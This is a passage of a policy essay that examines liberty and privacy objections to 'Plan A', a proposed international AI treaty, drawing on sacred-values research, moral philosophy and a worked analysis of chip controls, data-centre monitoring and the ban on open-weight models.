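Ramez Naam, who thinks a runaway intelligence explosion is improbable, objects to Plan A mainly because of its effect on liberty. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Naam lists the plan's main restrictions and says they violate at least the spirit of two amendments to the US Constitution: the First, which protects speech, the press, religion and assembly, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the authors mean well, but he calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". He profoundly disagrees with their belief that runaway AI is a greater danger than China's oppression of millions today, or than the ideologies that killed tens of millions in the last century.

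Mowshowitz largely accepts the plan's forecast. He thinks everyone will probably die by default and that no known light-touch measure would help much. He therefore replies that "any solution will involve the sacrifice of sacred values", since human survival is itself one of those values. On this view, a government that leaves AI companies alone for the sake of liberty risks human survival, so protecting survival requires giving up some liberty.

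A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or convenience, and they resent being asked to. The break-even calculation for Plan A assumes that enough safety can outweigh lost liberty. Someone who holds liberty sacred may object to the calculation itself, whatever its result.

### How people react to forbidden trades

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues asked students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists, to judge 14 kinds of purchase. Five were routine, such as buying food or paying a doctor. The other nine included votes, body parts for transplants, the right to a jury trial and a substitute to serve the buyer's prison sentence. The researchers calculated an outrage score from the students' anger, their harsh judgements of anyone who would allow the deal and their wish to shun or punish such people.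 The score averaged 2.7 for the routine purchases and 4.5 for the other nine. Those nine hardly annoyed the libertarians, while the Marxists disliked even some of the routine purchases.

Selling a vote is a taboo trade-off, an exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary good. In a tragic trade-off, someone must sacrifice one sacred value for another. To compare the two, Tetlock and colleagues told 228 people about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a dying five-year-old, or on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly and easily, and others that he decided only after long thought. The table shows their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

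| Robert's choice | Quick decision | Long thought |
|---|---|---|
| A boy's life or $1 million for the hospital (taboo) | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| One boy's life or another's (tragic) | 4.4 | 3.2 |

People judged Robert more favourably for thinking at length when he had to choose between two lives, but less favourably when he had to choose between a life and money. This was true even when he made the choice most people thought right. When he chose to save Johnny rather than keep the money, outrage averaged 3.4 if he had agonised over the decision and 1.5 if he hadn't.

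Anyone who defends a treaty with numbers should expect a similar reaction. A long analysis of how much privacy to give up for faster economic growth might offend readers more if it were more careful. The same analysis might earn their respect if they believed lives were at stake on both sides. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a violation once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic trade-off.

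The students had nothing at stake in Robert's hospital, but *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with people who had a great deal at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about. About 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees were classed as absolutists, meaning they would refuse however much their people stood to gain.

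Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

The money softened opposition among people who had only a strong preference, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side cut the odds of intense anger among absolutist students by about half, and the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. It didn't make people any more confident that the deal would work.

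One dispute over Plan A concerns a similar offer. Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't consider this an especially hard part of the problem "as long as the economics work out". That may be true of Canadians who care mainly about jobs and electricity bills, but a larger payment could harden the opposition of any who see the plan as a threat to national independence. The dividend that Plan A would pay citizens carries the same risk if its supporters present it as compensation for lost privacy.

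### How firmly people hold these values

Psychologists also use the term "protected values" for things that people say they would never trade. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that these values are absolute rules about actions, so people who hold them care more about what they themselves do than about the consequences. This would explain why they often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and why they refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys forests even when their purchase would make no difference.

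If protected values are rules that forbid actions, we would expect people who hold them to be especially reluctant to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one. Ritov and Baron found this in three experiments (*Protected values and omission bias*). Some participants would refuse a vaccine that killed even one child, though it would prevent an epidemic from killing 1,000, and people with a protected value for human life were the most reluctant. So the omission bias in the earlier vaccination studies may be partly a matter of principle.

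Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin got the opposite result in another paper called *Protected Values*. They gave 78 students four environmental problems, each with a choice between acting and doing nothing, where both options had the same expected outcome. Students with many protected values chose to act 66% of the time, compared with 45% for those with few. The difference from Baron's results is probably partly due to the questions. Baron's studies asked what people would never do, whereas Tanner and Medin asked what people should do however small the benefit. "Never spy on citizens" and "always protect children" can both be sacred values, but only the second requires action.

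Many protected values also weaken when somebody questions them. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people to imagine a benefit great enough to justify breaking their rule. In one experiment, the share of answers that called a value absolute fell from 48% to 34% after this exercise. The share didn't change for values that people hadn't reconsidered.

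Low probabilities had a similar effect. Baron and Leshner, who call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", asked 49 people whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, such as killing a few people allergic to it. When participants had said that no harm was acceptable, they still approved the wheat in 43% of cases if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in about 8% if the chance of harm was one in ten.

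An advocate could therefore ask objectors about particular cases, such as inspections of a few very large data centres, instead of whether they would give up liberty for safety. But none of these experiments concerned AI, and many of the participants were American students. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Scott Atran and Robert Axelrod, contrasts the usual reliance on such volunteers with its own random samples from groups in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Israeli and Palestinian absolutists may have been much harder to sway than students who had just answered a question about dolphins.

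### Why this does not refute the objection

Explaining a belief psychologically doesn't make it false. People disgusted by the sale of votes are right to oppose it, because a country where the rich could buy elections would soon stop being a democracy. Their disgust may also protect the rule against selling votes better than calculating the harm of each sale would, because a clever buyer could always argue that buying one more vote would do no harm.

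People can also have good practical reasons to refuse all exceptions. Baron and Leshner, who would like people to make more trade-offs, give the example of terrorism. Most political terrorists believe they are serving the greater good, and in hindsight nearly all were wrong. A person who knew this would do better never to commit terrorism, even when it seemed justified. Philosophers who judge rules by their consequences can make the same argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, they hope this will keep them from approving terrible acts, such as killing an innocent person, whenever they seem to have better consequences.

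Naam reasons much like this. When somebody told him that Plan A had many safeguards against authoritarianism, he agreed that its intentions were anti-authoritarian but called its proposals "profoundly authoritarian", and added that the 20th century had seen a lot of this. He is arguing from experience about what happens when well-meaning people acquire great power, and evidence about moral outrage doesn't answer that argument.

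Naam also does not treat liberty as sacred in the strict sense that Ginges and colleagues used. He has named the evidence that would change his mind, whereas an absolutist would refuse to compromise under any conditions. Mowshowitz suspects that people who ask for such evidence will change their standards when it arrives, and some of them may. But critics can say the same of advocates who treat survival as beyond compromise and never name a finding that would make them drop the plan.

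### Denying the violation

The simplest reply is that the proposal doesn't violate the value. Mowshowitz argues along these lines when he calls it hyperbolic to equate limits on chip use with fascism and communism. He is right that a government can license a dangerous machine without becoming a dictatorship.

That Plan A affects liberty in some way is harder to deny. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that a regulation can do harm both directly and through its enforcement. America's ban on cocaine stops people from using it, but also led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. An advocate who looks only at a chip rule's direct effect can honestly find very little wrong with it and miss most of what worries Naam.

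Legal arguments have the same weakness. The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, so a court might well approve inspections of large data centres. But Naam spoke of the amendment's spirit, and a programme can pass every legal test and still leave people feeling that officials are watching them.

Some proposals plainly violate a sacred value, so a denial would be false. An advocate may think the research bans in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty are justified, but they clearly restrict free inquiry. People tend to accept a violation once somebody has relabelled it as routine, so an advocate who persuades them with a false denial has avoided their objection without answering it.

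### Pointing to other intrusions

Mowshowitz also argues that the governments of free countries already violate the spirit of the two amendments much more seriously than Plan A would, and for far worse reasons. His examples include pandemic lockdowns, the two world wars, income tax reporting, the war on drugs, and rules about who may practise medicine or build a house. He says nobody should call America or Britain authoritarian because of these violations.

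This is a good answer to the claim that Plan A would by itself turn a country into a tyranny, but not to the claim that it would wrong people, because Mowshowitz would like to abolish many of the intrusions on his list. If the war on drugs was wrong, it can't justify another intrusion. The comparison is stronger against someone who approves of the existing intrusion. For instance, a person who supports inspections of nuclear plants should be able to say why a data centre that might produce something more dangerous deserves more privacy.

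Existing legal powers can be a reason for more caution. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal in the United States and have so far only been impractical. He considers this dangerous because the practical limits have been protecting people, and a new monitoring system might remove them. He also rejects the argument that surveillance is acceptable if an elected government orders it.

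A similar dispute arose in the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critical post about Plan A, which warned that the plan would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. One reader asked whether the US government couldn't already read conversations on the large commercial services. Another answered that it can compel companies to hand over records when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but would have to lie about its reasons to get other records. Direct access to the hardware would remove the need to lie. The two kinds of access might therefore expose the same conversation but differ in how many people would have to cooperate in an abuse.

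The first reader also thought governments would probably ban powerful open models even without Plan A. The critic agreed that this was likely but didn't see why he should "fold instead of fight". He compared folding to telling safety advocates to let the National Security Agency have a super-powerful AI because it was bound to want one. If a loss is coming anyway, Plan A is less to blame for it, but people may still object when Plan A supports it.

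### Changing the proposal

Sometimes an advocate can remove the offending part of a proposal. A member of the AI Futures Project told the critic that Plan A would still work without its ban on open models. He thought it would also work if much more AI use came under zero data retention, meaning that providers keep no record of what users ask or receive. He asked whether those changes would satisfy the critic, which was a better response than insisting that the critic had misunderstood liberty.

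The first change, giving up the ban, would protect one value but put lives at risk in a different way. Another reader predicted that without the ban, terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics. A member of the project agreed that this would probably happen eventually but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst.

Vitalik Buterin thinks people pay too little attention to the differences between kinds of "pause buttons". Mutually assured compute destruction, if it worked, would let any of a few parties shut down computing all over the world, including its own. He considers this much safer than a button that lets its owner shut down its enemies' computing and keep its own. A government would rarely be tempted to press a button that wrecked its own economy. That reluctance is one reason Tom Davidson doubts that governments would carry out a threat to press it.

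A redesign also has to survive after the deal begins. One reader argued that every plan with protections against its own enforcers has an otherwise identical version without them, which the governments in charge would always prefer. The reader asked why China would choose Plan A with zero data retention over Plan A without it. The project replied that there are degrees of concentrated power, and that several governments, some of them democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator. This is true, but it isn't a reason to expect the privacy rule to last.

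The most promising answer came from the reader who had asked about commercial services. Small European governments would want to use AI for state secrets without letting their neighbours read them, so they might audit one another's data centres for spying. Companies could then sell the same protection to ordinary customers. The critic doubted that foreigners would get this protection and trusted small private firms more. Still, a privacy rule that powerful governments need for themselves should be harder to drop than one that exists only because the people who proposed the plan care about it.

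The plan can't work without some intrusions, such as tracing the other side's chips. But the two governments can limit what inspectors see and what they do with the information. Whether existing methods are good enough is both a technical and a moral question.

### Calling the choice tragic

In his remark about sacred values, Mowshowitz presents the choice as a tragic one between liberty and human survival. The hospital experiment suggests that people will judge an advocate more kindly for weighing these two than for weighing liberty against prosperity. If the forecast is right, describing the choice this way is also honest.

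Somebody who rejects the forecast sees no tragedy. Naam has called the danger "a made up threat", so to him Mowshowitz is asking people to give up real liberty for protection from something imaginary. The hospital experiment avoided this problem because everyone knew both boys would die without a transplant. If Robert had merely predicted that the second boy would fall ill in 2030, participants who distrusted his prediction would have had good reason to be angry.

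The experiments with settlers and refugees give another reason for caution. In two of the six, the added benefit was peace instead of money. Settlers, for example, read that Israelis would live in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism. Absolutists still reacted worse than they did to the deal without the added benefit. Even if an advocate thinks survival is obviously sacred, an opponent may hear an appeal to it as an offer of safety in exchange for liberty.

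People may also find it easier to hold liberty sacred than survival. Baron and Ritov argue in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* that absolute rules against failing to act are fairly rare, because they could create endless obligations. A government can obey a rule against searching homes without cause by doing nothing, but no government could obey a rule against ever allowing a preventable death. Most people therefore treat survival as very important without treating every threat to it as a reason to override everything else.

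Many people also doubt that they have to choose between sacred values. When Baron and Leshner presented conflicts between two protected values, participants said in 23% of cases that such choices could always be avoided, compared with 12% for conflicts between ordinary values. Naam wants AI safety that preserves a decentralised, private and free society. Mowshowitz complains that this is a list of wishes without a proposal. He is right to ask for one, but his own claim that no gentle measure would help much needs evidence too. If audits and better security would do nearly as well as Plan A, the choice is avoidable and advocates shouldn't defend the plan as a tragic necessity.

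### Absolute rights, thresholds and dirty hands

An advocate who can't honestly use any of the earlier replies has to admit the violation and argue that it is justified. Some moral theories rule this out because they hold that a government must respect certain rights whatever happens. Such a theory is consistent if its rules only forbid actions, since a government can then obey all of them by refraining from those actions. Its defenders can also answer Mowshowitz by saying that the government's duty is to avoid violating liberty, and that an extinction somebody else causes isn't the government's violation.

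This implies that officials should let everyone die rather than carry out one unjustified search, which few people believe. Even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who built his political theory on individual rights, declined in 1974 to say whether those rights hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

Threshold deontology is the view that rights bind until the harm of respecting them passes some very high level. Police may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but perhaps they may to save a million. Below the threshold, benefits can't justify violating a right, so nobody could defend mass surveillance by showing that it slightly increased total welfare. Many people who call a right absolute probably believe something like this and have never considered a case above the threshold.

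Uncertainty makes the view harder to apply. Suppose a government may override a certain right to save 1,000 lives. Suppose also that superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving, and that if it does, a plan would cut the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the plan would save 3,200 lives on average. If this average counts, the plan passes the 1,000-life threshold, and the right gives almost no protection against anyone who can describe an unlikely catastrophe.

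The theory needs a second threshold, for how likely the danger must be, somewhere between one in a million and one in two. Requiring the danger to be more likely than not seems far too strict, because it would forbid the government to act on a 40% chance of extinction.

Critics object that any such line is arbitrary. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander made this objection to threshold deontology in 2000. If the line is 1,000 lives, the police must let 999 people die rather than violate a right, but if one more person wanders into danger, they may violate it to save everybody. The 999 would then have a reason to talk someone into joining them, which is a strange result for a theory of rights.

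Defenders can reply that vague boundaries are common. Nobody knows exactly how many grains make a heap, but we can still tell that three are too few and a million are enough. This reply works well for extreme cases but helps less with AI, where people disagree by a factor of a thousand or more about how probable the danger is, and each side can put the threshold wherever it supports their conclusion. Advocates would be more convincing if they named a threshold before estimating the danger, and set a higher one for worse violations. Inspecting a warehouse full of chips should require much less justification than reading private messages, which should require less than imprisoning a scientist.

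Someone who violates a sacred value may do wrong even when the violation is justified. In a 1973 essay, the political philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a newly elected leader who must decide whether to have a captured rebel tortured. The rebel probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. Walzer thought the leader might be right to order the torture and would still be guilty of a moral crime. He called this the problem of dirty hands. He wanted leaders to feel that guilt, because he thought those who didn't would soon find such orders easy to give. He later argued that the gravest violations could be justified only in a "supreme emergency", when the survival of a whole community is threatened.

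Many philosophers find this contradictory. If the leader chose the best available option, they say, he should regret having to choose it but has no reason to feel guilty. Even if they are right about guilt, the idea still has a practical use. A biologist who loses a laboratory to a research ban may have broken no law and endangered nobody. The government owes that person an explanation, fair compensation and a way back to work when the danger passes, even if the ban's benefits outweigh the harm it does.

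Acknowledging the wrong may also make agreement easier. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, who said in 2006 that his side could talk about negotiating over the right of return once Israel apologised for 1948. An apology adds nothing to the material value of a deal. Officials can apologise insincerely, so people who lose liberties under an AI treaty should also want a court that can order compensation.

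### Imposing a risk of death

Advocates can reply that building superintelligence would itself violate people's rights. A drunk driver wrongs other people on the road even if he gets home without hitting anyone, because he exposed them to a serious danger they hadn't agreed to. A company that built a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone would be doing the same to 8 billion people. Property rights and freedom of research don't include a right to do that. On this argument, a ban on such a project protects people's rights, as a ban on drunk driving does.

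The right not to be put at risk also needs a threshold, because even sober drivers sometimes kill people, and a rule against imposing any risk would ban all driving. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public for the good of society. A 10% risk is a thousand times that limit if the company imposes it within one year, and a hundred times if it spreads the risk over ten.

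This makes the countercharge useful against people who think superintelligence is unlikely but possible. Suppose it has a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten years, and a 55% chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then 0.55%, or about 1 in 1,800 per year, which is still more than five times the British limit. Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 1 in 10,000 gets a risk well below the limit, so by that estimate the builders are doing nothing unusual.

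Opponents of a treaty can make a similar complaint on behalf of patients who would die waiting for a cure. They can also object that a treaty would itself create some threats, such as a greater chance of tyranny, which its supporters can't excuse by pointing to the people building AI.

The countercharge also applies to fewer people than the advocates' plans do. It gives a reason to stop a company from training a system that might kill everyone, but not to read the messages of someone who asks an AI for help with a divorce, since that person has endangered nobody. Advocates who want to monitor ordinary users have to defend that separately, even if they have won the argument for restricting companies.

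### Which reply fits which value

The best reply therefore depends on the value and on which part of the proposal threatens it. In the last row of the table, people who want AI development to continue must answer the charge.

| Value | Who invokes it | Most suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Naam and the critic of Plan A | Redesign the monitoring so that it reveals as little as possible, and give powerful parties their own reasons to keep it that way |
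| Property | Maxwell Tabarrok, who opposes big sacrifices of property rights | Point to safety rules that owners of other dangerous equipment already accept, and compensate owners who lose by the change |
| Free inquiry | Naam, through the First Amendment | Admit the loss, and justify each ban on research separately |
| National self-government | Corbitt, on behalf of Canadian voters, and countries with no say in the deal | Redesign the deal to give them a vote, and don't rely on payments |
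| Open software | Buterin and the critic of Plan A | Present the choice as tragic, but only for models that could help someone kill on a huge scale |
| Survival | Mowshowitz and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Deny the threat with a forecast they can defend, or show that their safeguards bring the risk below a stated limit |

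## A worked case: do controls on AI chips threaten liberty?

Several critics called Plan A's controls on AI chips "Orwellian" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, argues in Astral Codex Ten that governments already regulate much duller industries in the same way. He recalls a story in which technology executives kept telling a Washington insider that only a world dictatorship could enforce some rule, and the insider kept replying that the government had regulated eggs, or perhaps milk, like that for fifty years.

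The two sides are mostly arguing about different rules. Alexander has a good answer about chip factories and the companies that buy chips. The most careful critics worry about the data centres that would handle people's conversations with AI, and his answer about those is much weaker.

### What the rules would require

The table lists the rules Alexander describes and separates their direct costs from the powers that enforcement would give officials.

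| Who or what | Requirement | Direct cost | Power for officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Register and accept inspections | Paperwork, slightly dearer chips | Knowing who receives every AI chip |
| Companies that buy AI chips | Register, accept inspections and get permission to resell | Delays and a smaller second-hand market | Refusing a company they dislike |
| Data centres with AI chips | Register, accept inspections and resist cyberattacks | Better security, which is expensive | Entering the buildings where AI runs |
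| The chips themselves | Eventually, software that lets the United States or China halt them | Development and the risk of a mistaken shutdown | Stopping a company's computing |
| Data centres that train AI | Publish basic facts, such as the size of training runs, and prove which code they run | Lost trade secrets | Spotting and banning kinds of research |

Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, which would offset a 5% increase in less than two months.

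He leaves out a larger cost. Plan A would also make companies publish their training methods, and the AI Futures Project accepts in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that its policies would dramatically cut AI companies' profits in the short run, compared with an unrestrained race. The project wants this effect, because a company that can't keep a new algorithm to itself has less reason to look for one. Someone who cares mainly about property rights could reasonably object to this more than to anything in the table. But lost profits don't reduce anyone's privacy, so they don't support the talk of a panopticon.

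### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares the chip rules with American controls on potentially addictive medicines, such as the anxiety drug Xanax and the stimulant Adderall. Factories that make these drugs must register with the government and submit to inspections. Pharmacies must do the same, and also show that they are secure and record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult.

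He says from experience that the system is a nuisance. Doctors fill in extra forms and argue with pharmacists, patients miss prescriptions when something goes wrong, and there are occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, companies keep bringing out new versions of stimulants, and the controls haven't turned America into a dystopia.

He concludes that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. This is a rough compromise between three guesses: his own (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th), and the AI model Claude Fable's (60th to 97th). In all three, a fairly ordinary industry becomes a heavily regulated one, though the change in the expert's guess is about twice as large as in the others.

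The bigger problem is that the scale measures annoyance to companies. A law that made telephone companies send the police a copy of every call might be easy for them to obey. It would then barely move them up the scale, even though their customers would lose far more than the companies would.

The comparison is convincing for factories and buyers. A few large companies own the chip factories, and inspecting them wouldn't require officials to learn anything about the public. The comparison is much less convincing for data centres. An official with access to the prescription database can find out who takes Xanax, but one who can read a data centre's traffic can find out what people asked, what they are planning and what they are afraid of.

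### Phones and laptops

Nobody would need a licence for an ordinary computer. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. Linking many small chips together works badly, because they have too little memory and lose too much time waiting for data from one another. The largest successful training run spread over different places has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just be able to gather that many, but not in secret.

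This margin would shrink if people owned many more devices. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, Plan A would have governments limit production with tradable permits, make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI, or both. Buyers might pay more but still wouldn't need a licence. Alexander says production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at its current rate of growth. But Plan A forecasts explosive economic growth, which would probably bring that date forward. People who accept that forecast should therefore treat these measures as likely. A tax on phones would be a minor restriction on liberty, but preventing people from running certain programs on their own laptops would be a more serious one.

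Better algorithms would shrink the margin too. A commenter on Plan A's announcement feared that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to build dangerous AI on modest hardware, and wanted strict limits on sharing such discoveries. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that limits on speech are generally bad and would probably make it harder for the public to assess the dangers of AI. The member was still open to them if there was enough political support and someone found a way to reduce the harm. If dangerous AI no longer needed a lot of chips, controls on chips would stop sparing ordinary people, and governments would have to watch researchers instead.

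### The January 2026 rules

Alexander also argues that the critics are inconsistent. He lists five controls on chips, including identity checks on customers and on customers' customers, and asks whether readers would call them dystopian. He then reveals that the Trump administration enacted all five in January 2026. As far as he knows, no one who thinks Plan A would end human freedom had commented on them.

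The official text gives this argument only limited support. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires identity checks, physical security where the chips end up, and tests by an independent American laboratory. But it covers chips exported to China and Macau, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. An American company that buys the same chips for a data centre in Texas doesn't have to meet these conditions. The rule also lets the laboratory test just a sample from each batch, whereas Alexander writes that chipmakers must submit every chip.

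The rule made exports easier. The government's default had been to refuse these licences, and it now considers each application separately. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

A company can avoid these conditions by selling its chips elsewhere, but under Plan A it couldn't buy AI chips at all without registering. Critics can therefore accept the January rule and oppose Plan A without contradicting themselves. The rule is still evidence that such checks are practical. It also gives critics some reason to worry, because it shows how quickly a government can change the way it uses its powers over chips. The bureau didn't have to ask for public comments first, and the rule took effect on the day it was published.

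Alexander's other example is closer to what people fear. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided not to. AI companies already read some conversations and consider reporting them, so it would be wrong to compare Plan A with a world of perfect privacy. But people who dislike this monitoring can still change provider or run a model on their own computer.

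### If the whole economy runs on AI

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contains the strongest criticism of the plan's effect on privacy. It is probably by 1a3orn, a pseudonymous blogger whom the AI Futures Project counts among its constructive critics. The critic starts from the project's own forecast that AI will do most of the world's work. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, anyone with access to the data centres will have access to nearly everything that matters. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer, and asks whether such universal oversight has ever been justified.

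The plan's supporters can't easily dismiss this argument, because it becomes stronger if their forecast is right. Someone who expects AI to remain a modest tool has less reason to fear the monitoring or to want it.

The access would come from network taps, devices that copy the data entering and leaving the racks of chips. Inspectors would use the copies to check that a data centre was answering its customers and not secretly training a new model. According to the critic, governments could read this traffic as ordinary text. Alexander doesn't mention the taps in his list of rules, which is the main reason his defence and this criticism seem to be about different plans.

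Plan A protects users through zero data retention, but the critic points out that the plan limits how much computing can run under this rule. The limits are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. The last column divides each limit among 8 billion people.

| Privacy rule | Worldwide limit in H100-equivalents | Share of the total | Computing per person |
|---|---|---|---|
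| Guaranteed zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One chip for every 80,000 people |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% | One chip for every 80 people |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | 12.5 chips each |

Under the probabilistic form, providers would presumably keep a random sample of conversations. If they kept one in a thousand, a person who had 20 conversations a day would have about seven on record each year. A secret mentioned in only one conversation would probably not be recorded, but a habit that came up regularly would be recorded eventually.

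The computing in the first row might cover a good deal of private life, even though the amount is tiny. Suppose a small model on one H100 can write 10,000 words a second in total. Eighty thousand people could then each get about 10,800 words a day, plenty for advice about an illness or a divorce. Much of the computing in the last row would presumably run robots, factories and research, where monitoring threatens trade secrets more than anyone's personal life. The 99.9% figure therefore overstates how much of a person's life officials could see.

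But the guarantee would cover only weaker models, so an opposition party that wanted to be sure of its privacy would have to plan its campaign with worse advice than the government could get. A journalist investigating a ministry or a lawyer suing one would have the same problem. The privacy of people like these does the most to protect everyone else's freedom, and the plan as written doesn't protect them well enough.

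But inspectors might not need to read anything. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which a company gives inspectors only signed hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. Nobody can practically work out a conversation from its hash, but if the company later altered the conversation, the hash would no longer match. Inspectors could pick some hashes at random and make the company put the original data into a secure computer, which would report only what both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether an approved model wrote the answers.

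The drawback is that the company has to keep the originals for as long as the inspector might ask for them. During that time it can't offer zero data retention, and a court could order it to hand them over. Limiting the period to a day or two would reduce the danger. Plan A also proposes removing the fast connections between racks, which training needs much more than conversation does, and inspectors could confirm the removal without seeing any messages. The critic's objection is a reason not to install the taps until someone shows that methods like these work at full scale, and a reason to redesign the monitoring if they do.

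### The ban on new open-weight models

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. When a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a provider or inspector seeing the conversation. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search for copies of the old ones, but they would fall further behind newer models.

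Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, though he thinks it may be smaller than it looks. The latest open models cost over $100 million to train. If a model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may not want to give it away. Governments may ban open models anyway. The American government banned Claude Fable because it feared people would use the model for hacking and terrorism, and it lifted the ban only when Anthropic promised more safeguards. Nobody can enforce such safeguards on a model that users can alter.

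The argument about cost does little to support the plan. If no company would release these models, the ban would be harmless but pointless. If some would, the ban would take away something people want.

Alexander also says that the ban has nothing to do with surveillance, because nobody would check people's computers. He is right about how governments would enforce it, but people can accept monitored data centres more easily if they have an alternative, and the ban would gradually remove the best one. The critic compares open models to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it. If enough people encrypt their messages, the government can't treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who begins to fear the government can switch to it. Small companies can also run open models on their own servers and sell a more private service.

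Plan A would make companies publish their research instead, so that others could build equally good models. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Alexander is less hopeful, noting that the United States can order foreign companies to block American users and that these companies always comply. Users could get around the block with software that hides their location. Mostly only technically skilled people would do so, but he adds that only they could use open models anyway.

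The AI Futures Project argues that published research is also better than published weights for people who want to check whether an AI is working for them. They could read the training code, whereas the weights are numbers that nobody can yet interpret. One commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* preferred the weights, because more of the existing methods for examining a model work with weights alone. A member of the project admitted in reply that the passage was somewhat misleading. Most of the training data would sit in a closed database, so outsiders could fully audit it only by sending in AIs.

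Neither kind of openness restores the unmonitored use of AI that the ban takes away. Someone who has read all of a model's training code may be confident that the model has no hidden loyalties, but they still can't ask it a question without going through a monitored data centre.

### Krier's fear of the state

Séb Krier thinks Plan A guards too much against companies and too little against governments. He says commercial concentration is bad, but the state was more often behind the horrors of the past. Plan A would give the state network taps and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute. He objects that the plan's checks are meant to catch anyone who breaks the deal, when they should also stop officials from abusing it. In his view, moving power from companies to the state does not solve the problem of concentrated power.

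The project replies that the American government already has this power and can see what is happening in a data centre if it wants to. The president can take over a company's work under the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence. He can also ruin a company's business by using export controls to block a model.

A commenter objected that a president who tried this would use up a lot of political capital and might lose in court. That difference is important because an official who has to fight for access each time will probably ask for it less often than one who already has a tap on every rack. In the same discussion, a member of the project conceded that Plan A gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and called this a "genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to use that role badly.

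The project's better reply is that transparency would spread the power, because the public and foreign governments would see what only the American government can see today. Currently, an administration can block a model without the public learning whether it was more dangerous than its competitors. If everybody could study how companies trained their models, a president would find it harder to punish a company out of spite and claim safety as the reason.

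This answers Krier fairly well on the government's power over AI companies, but not on its power over their customers. The published records would come from data centres that train AI. Records from data centres that serve customers would have to stay private, because customers don't want their conversations published, so the public couldn't easily tell whether an official had misused a tap there. Foreign inspectors might notice, but a Chinese inspector has little reason to protect an American dissident, and an American inspector in China might not be able to protect a Chinese one.

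A member of the project also said that total research transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A", and that looser rules would be compatible with it. This may make the plan easier to negotiate, but governments could then carry out what would still count as Plan A without the full safeguard on which its answer to Krier depends.

### Whether the default path would be worse

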